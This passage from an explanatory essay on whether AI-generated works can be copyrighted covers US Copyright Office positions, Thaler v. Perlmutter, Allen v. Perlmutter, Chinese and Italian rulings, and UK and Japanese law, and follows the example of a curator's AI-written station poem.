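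Choosing an output doesn't make the user its author either. Some people who commented on the Office's plans argued that a user who keeps prompting until the picture looks right is like a painter who keeps dabbing at the canvas. Lawyers call this idea "authorship by adoption". It goes back to a 1951 case about engravings, in which the court speculated that a copyist startled by thunder might make a slip, like the result and claim it. The Office replies that the slip would be the copyist's own work, while a generated image isn't the user's. The law professor Daniel Gervais compares the user to someone who walks into a gallery wanting a painting of an elephant at sunset and finds one. The Office agrees that selecting a single output "is not itself a creative act".

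Copyright gives the curator less credit than most of the other measures do. By the panel's ratings, choosing the poem improved the result more than rewriting the two lines did, but only the rewriting can count toward copyright.

The part of the Office's argument that relies on randomness is weaker than the rest. The Office's own report notes that Midjourney, an image generator, lets users fix the random starting point and get nearly the same picture each time. If the curator could fix the starting point for her poem, the same prompt would always return the same text, but she still wouldn't have chosen its words. The stronger argument is that the prompt leaves most of the expression open, even when the output is repeatable.

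### What does count

A person can get copyright protection for a work that includes AI output by contributing her own material that is still visible in the final work, by changing the output, or by arranging it with other material.

The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* gives the example of *Rose Enigma*, which the artist Kris Kashtanova made by running a hand-drawn figure through an image generator. The drawing's outlines are still recognisable in the result, so the Copyright Office registered the drawing as it appears there, but not what the generator added. Skadden's *Copyright Office Publishes Report on Copyrightability of AI-Generated Materials* (2025) discusses a case in which the Office refused registration. Ankit Sahni had software apply the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* to his own photograph. He claimed the whole picture, although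 the software had decided how to combine the photograph with the painting.

By the same reasoning, if the curator had pasted in a stanza of her own and it had remained in the poem, the stanza would still be hers.

Human changes and arrangements must meet about the same minimum for copyright as any other work. Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability* notes that arranging only two or three elements is generally not enough. Two registrations show what can be enough.

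Kris Kashtanova wrote the text of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and generated its pictures with Midjourney, using what they described as hundreds or thousands of prompts. The U.S. Copyright Office registered the book, then learned how the pictures were made and replaced the registration with a narrower one in 2023. The new registration covers the text and the way Kashtanova selected and arranged the words and pictures, but not the individual pictures.

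*A Single Piece of American Cheese* contains no human-written text. Kent Keirsey, chief executive of the software company Invoke, generated a starting image, then marked regions of it for the software to fill again, about 35 times in all. The Office first refused the application, then accepted it in January 2025 after seeing a time-lapse video of the process. The registration covers Keirsey's selection, coordination and arrangement of AI-generated material.

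Choosing can count toward copyright if there are enough choices and they fit together. Suppose the model had written eight versions of each of the 12 lines, and the curator had built the poem by choosing one version of each. She might have a claim to the combination, although the model wrote every word. Picking a complete poem from 64 gives her no such claim. The difference makes some sense, since the 12 choices take 36 bits to record and the single pick takes six, but the Copyright Office doesn't count bits and hasn't said how many choices would be enough.

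### Two lawsuits

Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his "Creativity Machine" as its author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The court pointed out that copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years and that some rights pass to a widow, widower or children, provisions that make no sense for a machine. On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (The Tokyo Ticker, *Six prompts, 15 minutes, no copyright*, 2026), which left the ruling in place without making it a Supreme Court precedent.

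Thaler told the Copyright Office that the machine made the picture by itself, so the courts never had to decide how much a person must contribute for a work to be copyrighted. That is the question in nearly every other case.

*Allen v. Perlmutter* raises the question of how much human input copyright requires. Jason Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at a state art competition in 2022. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, Allen entered prompts at least 624 times, and each time Midjourney returned a grid of four images. He picked one, asked for variations, picked again, fixed flaws in Photoshop and increased the resolution. He refused to show the Office his prompts because, in his view, revealing them would be like explaining a magic trick.

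The Office accepted that Allen had added some creative work after Midjourney generated the image. It offered to consider registering that part if he disclaimed the rest, meaning he would state that he wasn't claiming it. Allen insisted on claiming the whole picture, so the Office refused to register it.

Allen asked the court in August 2025 to rule in his favour without a trial, and the Copyright Office made the same request on its own behalf in January 2026. As of June 2026, Law360's case page, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, listed no ruling.

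Even a clear ruling in Allen's case may not settle how copyright applies to newer models. The Office argues that nothing suggests Allen's first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney handled the 624th, and that he could only accept each image whole or try again. It adds that the case doesn't concern newer models that can edit an existing image in response to plain instructions. A curator who tells a current chatbot to keep a poem but make its fourth line plainer is editing in this newer way. The 2025 report leaves room for a different conclusion if users gain enough control over the expression.

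### A line through the poem, not a share of it

The U.S. Copyright Office requires applicants whose work contains more than a trivial amount of AI material to disclose it and briefly describe what they made themselves, but it doesn't calculate how much of the work is human-made. It told Allen that it didn't need a list of his tools or "the precise proportions" each had produced.

There are therefore two thresholds. The person's own part must show a little creativity, and the AI's part must be big enough to need a disclaimer. The station poem clearly meets the second, because 84 of its 100 words are the model's. This is how the Office would probably treat what the curator did:

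| What she did | Does it count? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Decided on a poem about the station | No | It's an idea |
| Wrote a short prompt | No | It conveyed ideas, and the model chose the words |
| Picked one poem and rejected 63 | No | She accepted the model's expression |
| Rewrote two lines | Probably | The 16 words are her own expression |
| Published it | No | Publishing adds no expression |

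She could register the two lines she rewrote and disclaim the other ten lines of the poem. Another newsletter could then reprint those ten without her permission, but not the whole poem. If she had rewritten ten lines, she would have used the same form, and the registration would have covered those ten.

A percentage doesn't show which lines the other newsletter may use. But an editor can't use the registration to split a fee, because it doesn't set a value on two lines out of 12.

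The test also distinguishes some of the four histories. If the curator wrote every word, the whole poem is protected. If she rewrote two lines, only those lines are. She gets no protection if she took the first poem that came back, if a program posted it unread, or if she read all 64 and printed the best one unchanged.

Copyright protection can also depend on length in odd ways. American law doesn't protect single words or short phrases, so changing "nobody" to "everybody" in a line about the last train would earn no protection, even though it reverses the meaning. Rewriting a whole stanza without changing its meaning probably would earn protection.

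If she had chosen six of the 64 poems and put them in order, she might have a claim to the selection and the order, but anybody could still copy the individual poems. Spending a month on the prompts would not help her, because courts judge originality from the work, not the labour behind it. They do still need some of the history to know who made which part.

### What proves it?

That history is often hard to establish. Authors Alliance's *Copyrightability and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from a group that represents authors, notes that American registration requires very little information and no documents. Nobody has told creators what evidence would persuade a court in a later dispute. Keirsey happened to have a time-lapse video, which was enough for the Office.

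Courts in China have dealt with the question of evidence more often. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), Liu had illustrated an online poem with a picture of a young woman that Li had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, without Li's permission. The Beijing Internet Court awarded Li 500 yuan (about $70), holding that Li owned the copyright because Li had chosen and ordered the prompts, set the parameters and adjusted the picture until it looked right. The U.S. Copyright Office treats nearly the same acts as supplying ideas and re-rolling dice.

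Later claimants in China have lost because they couldn't show what they had done. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang rejected a designer's claim to pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs, partly because the designer had no original record of generating them. The same year, the Beijing Internet Court rejected a claim to a picture of a cat pendant. The claimant had re-created the process afterwards, and the court didn't accept this as proof of the original process. Chinese courts seem willing to credit prompting, but only when the claimant has something like a record of the process made at the time.

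An Italian court took a similar approach in November 2026, in a case about Italian Brainrot, a set of AI-generated meme characters with mock-Italian names. According to The Tokyo Ticker, a French rights company and two creators, based in Indonesia and Brazil, asked the Court of Genoa to stop the sale of trading cards, figures and sticker albums. Their main evidence was a reconstructed ChatGPT session for the lead character, which lasted about 14 minutes and contained six prompts, plus a seventh whose result the creator discarded. Brumfiel (2026) reports in *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* that Tung Tung Sahur, one of the best-known characters, took seven prompts.

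The judge refused the request. Italy changed its copyright law in 2025 to protect works made with AI tools if they result from the author's own intellectual work. The judge found that "only 15 minutes" of prompting didn't show such work, and that an unsigned list of characters and an unproven description of the creative process didn't either. The order is provisional, and the claimants can still argue unfair competition at a full trial.

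It isn't clear how much the 15 minutes mattered. If the judge took the short session as a sign that little creative work had gone into the character, a longer session might have helped in Genoa, but it wouldn't in Washington, where Allen's 624 prompts didn't help him.

British law could give the station curator more copyright than American law does. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (Elmahjub, 2025) describes a 1988 British law that treats whoever made the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author. On a plain reading, the curator could be the author of all 12 lines, but the UK's Intellectual Property Office has been unsure whether the law covers modern generators. Japan's 2024 guidance, which isn't binding, is closer to the American approach. It normally protects what a person creatively adds to AI output and leaves the rest to be decided case by case.

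So the same poem, made in the same way, could be entirely hers in one country and one-sixth hers in another.

### Is the line arbitrary?

The most common objection is that photographs have had copyright in the United States since the 19th century, even though a machine makes the picture when the photographer presses a button. Authors Alliance quotes an example from the Office's manual in which ten members of a photography club take pictures of the Washington Monument on the same afternoon. Some of the pictures are remarkably similar, but the Office registers all ten. Allen has also compared using Midjourney to using a camera.

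The Office replies that copyright protects only the choices a photographer makes. In the 1884 case that settled the matter, the photographer Napoleon Sarony had posed his subject, chosen the costume and draperies, and arranged the light. A more recent case concerned a photograph of a father carrying his daughter on his shoulders outside a church. The court held that the photographer's copyright didn't cover the pose, the clothes or the church.

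The U.S. Copyright Office gives a similar answer to people who mention Jackson Pollock, who couldn't control exactly where his paint would land. Pollock chose the colours, layers and placement, and made the movements himself. The Office considers how much the person controls, not how predictable the result is.

This answer works well for Sarony and Pollock but less well for the photography club. Someone who points a phone at the monument decides where to stand and when to take the picture, while the phone sets the focus and exposure. Allen said that his prompts specified the subject, composition, tone and use of colour. The Office doesn't ask the ten photographers which of those things they controlled, so in practice it presumes that they made choices, while someone who used a generator has to show that they did.

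Elmahjub thinks that burden is in the right place. On this view, works are free for everybody to use unless there is a good reason to protect them, and a user who can't foresee the final words or brushstrokes hasn't given one. The same prompt can produce a completely different picture if one random number changes. The economist Joshua Gans disagrees in *The US Copyright Office is Anti-Prompt*, arguing that the rules neglect human insight.

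The station curator made a real contribution by recognising the one poem in 64 that her readers would like. But if the law protected that insight, someone could generate a million station poems, tick the good ones and claim to own them all, which would leave less for other people to write about the station. It may be fair to credit her for the choice without letting her stop others from using the poem.

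### Does the public agree?

The Office received more than 10,000 comments before writing its report, and about half dealt with whether AI works should have copyright. Most of those commenters thought that material made entirely by AI shouldn't, and that existing law was adequate. They disagreed about works that a person had contributed to. But the commenters chose to write in, and many were companies, trade groups or professional artists, so they don't represent the public.

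In *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (2025), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles asked 432 ordinary people about this question. They held an art competition with prize money, in which some participants made images with a generator and others judged them. Participants thought that making AI art took creativity and effort but not skill. They were most likely to name the person who used the generator, and the artists whose work had trained it, as the authors and copyright owners. Those who made images rated their own more favourably than other people's, which may have made some of them more generous to users.

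American law gives the user no copyright in an unedited AI-generated image, and it gives none to the artists whose work was used to train the generator.

The IBM employees and the people who divided the money from *Edmond de Belamy* also gave some credit for commissioning or selecting a work. But a legal right to stop copying is separate from a share of the authorship or money. A survey could ask about them separately, first whether the station curator deserves her name under the poem, and then whether she should be able to stop the next town's newsletter from printing it.
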